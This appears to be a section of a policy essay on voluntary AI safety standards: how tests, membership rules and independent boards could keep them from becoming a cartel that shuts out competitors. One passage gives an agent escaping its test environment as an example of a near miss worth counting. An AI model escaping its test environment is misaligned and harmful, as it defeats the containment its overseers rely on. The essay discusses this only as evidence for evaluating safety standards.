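A size threshold could spare small firms the cost of tests, but a small firm can also build a dangerous model, perhaps by starting from someone else's. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the proposed Frontier Act would base audits on a company's revenue and resources. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill would also set duties according to what a system can do, with the lightest requirements for companies that only use other firms' AI tools. A voluntary standard could similarly base its tests on a model's abilities and only its fees on the developer's revenue.

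Open membership on equal terms would stop the leading firms from simply refusing a competitor, but it would not help a firm that the tests exclude. Open-weight developers would need a chance to show that they can reduce the same risk in another way, such as by removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release.

An independent board could make the rules less favourable to the leading firms. Its members would have to be independent of the developers and of their investors and suppliers. *The "Safety" Cartel* notes that Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI and that Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, so an executive from either would be a poor choice as an outside director. Directors who know enough to judge the tests may have worked for one of the developers.

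Published criteria would let a rejected firm see why it failed and appeal the decision. But a developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass them. The board could publish the methods and pass marks in advance but keep the questions secret. If a firm appeals, the board could let an outside reviewer see the questions.

### Telling a safety standard from a barrier

A real safety standard should sometimes inconvenience the firms that wrote it. If members' models occasionally fail and the members hold them back, that is good evidence the standard restrains everyone. If members always pass and newcomers usually fail, the tests may be biased, or the newcomers may be less careful. A second evaluator could help show which by regrading a sample of models without knowing who made them.

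Among models used for similar work, those that pass the tests should also cause fewer dangerous incidents than those that fail. Disasters are too rare to check this quickly, so researchers would have to count near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment but does no damage. They would need to count them the same way at member and outside firms, because a firm that looks harder for near misses will find more.

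Another sign of members' motives would be how they react when an outsider finds a cheaper way to show that a model is safe. If they care about safety, they should welcome the new method and probably adopt it. If they reject it without a technical reason, they may value the cost of the old test because it keeps competitors out.

The best evidence of whether a joint slowdown serves safety or profit would be how the firms use the time and money it frees up. Four developers that each saved a billion dollars by training one fewer model could spend the money on safety research and set in advance a test that their models must pass for the slowdown to end. If they kept the money and extended the slowdown after their models passed, customers would have good reason to call it a cartel.
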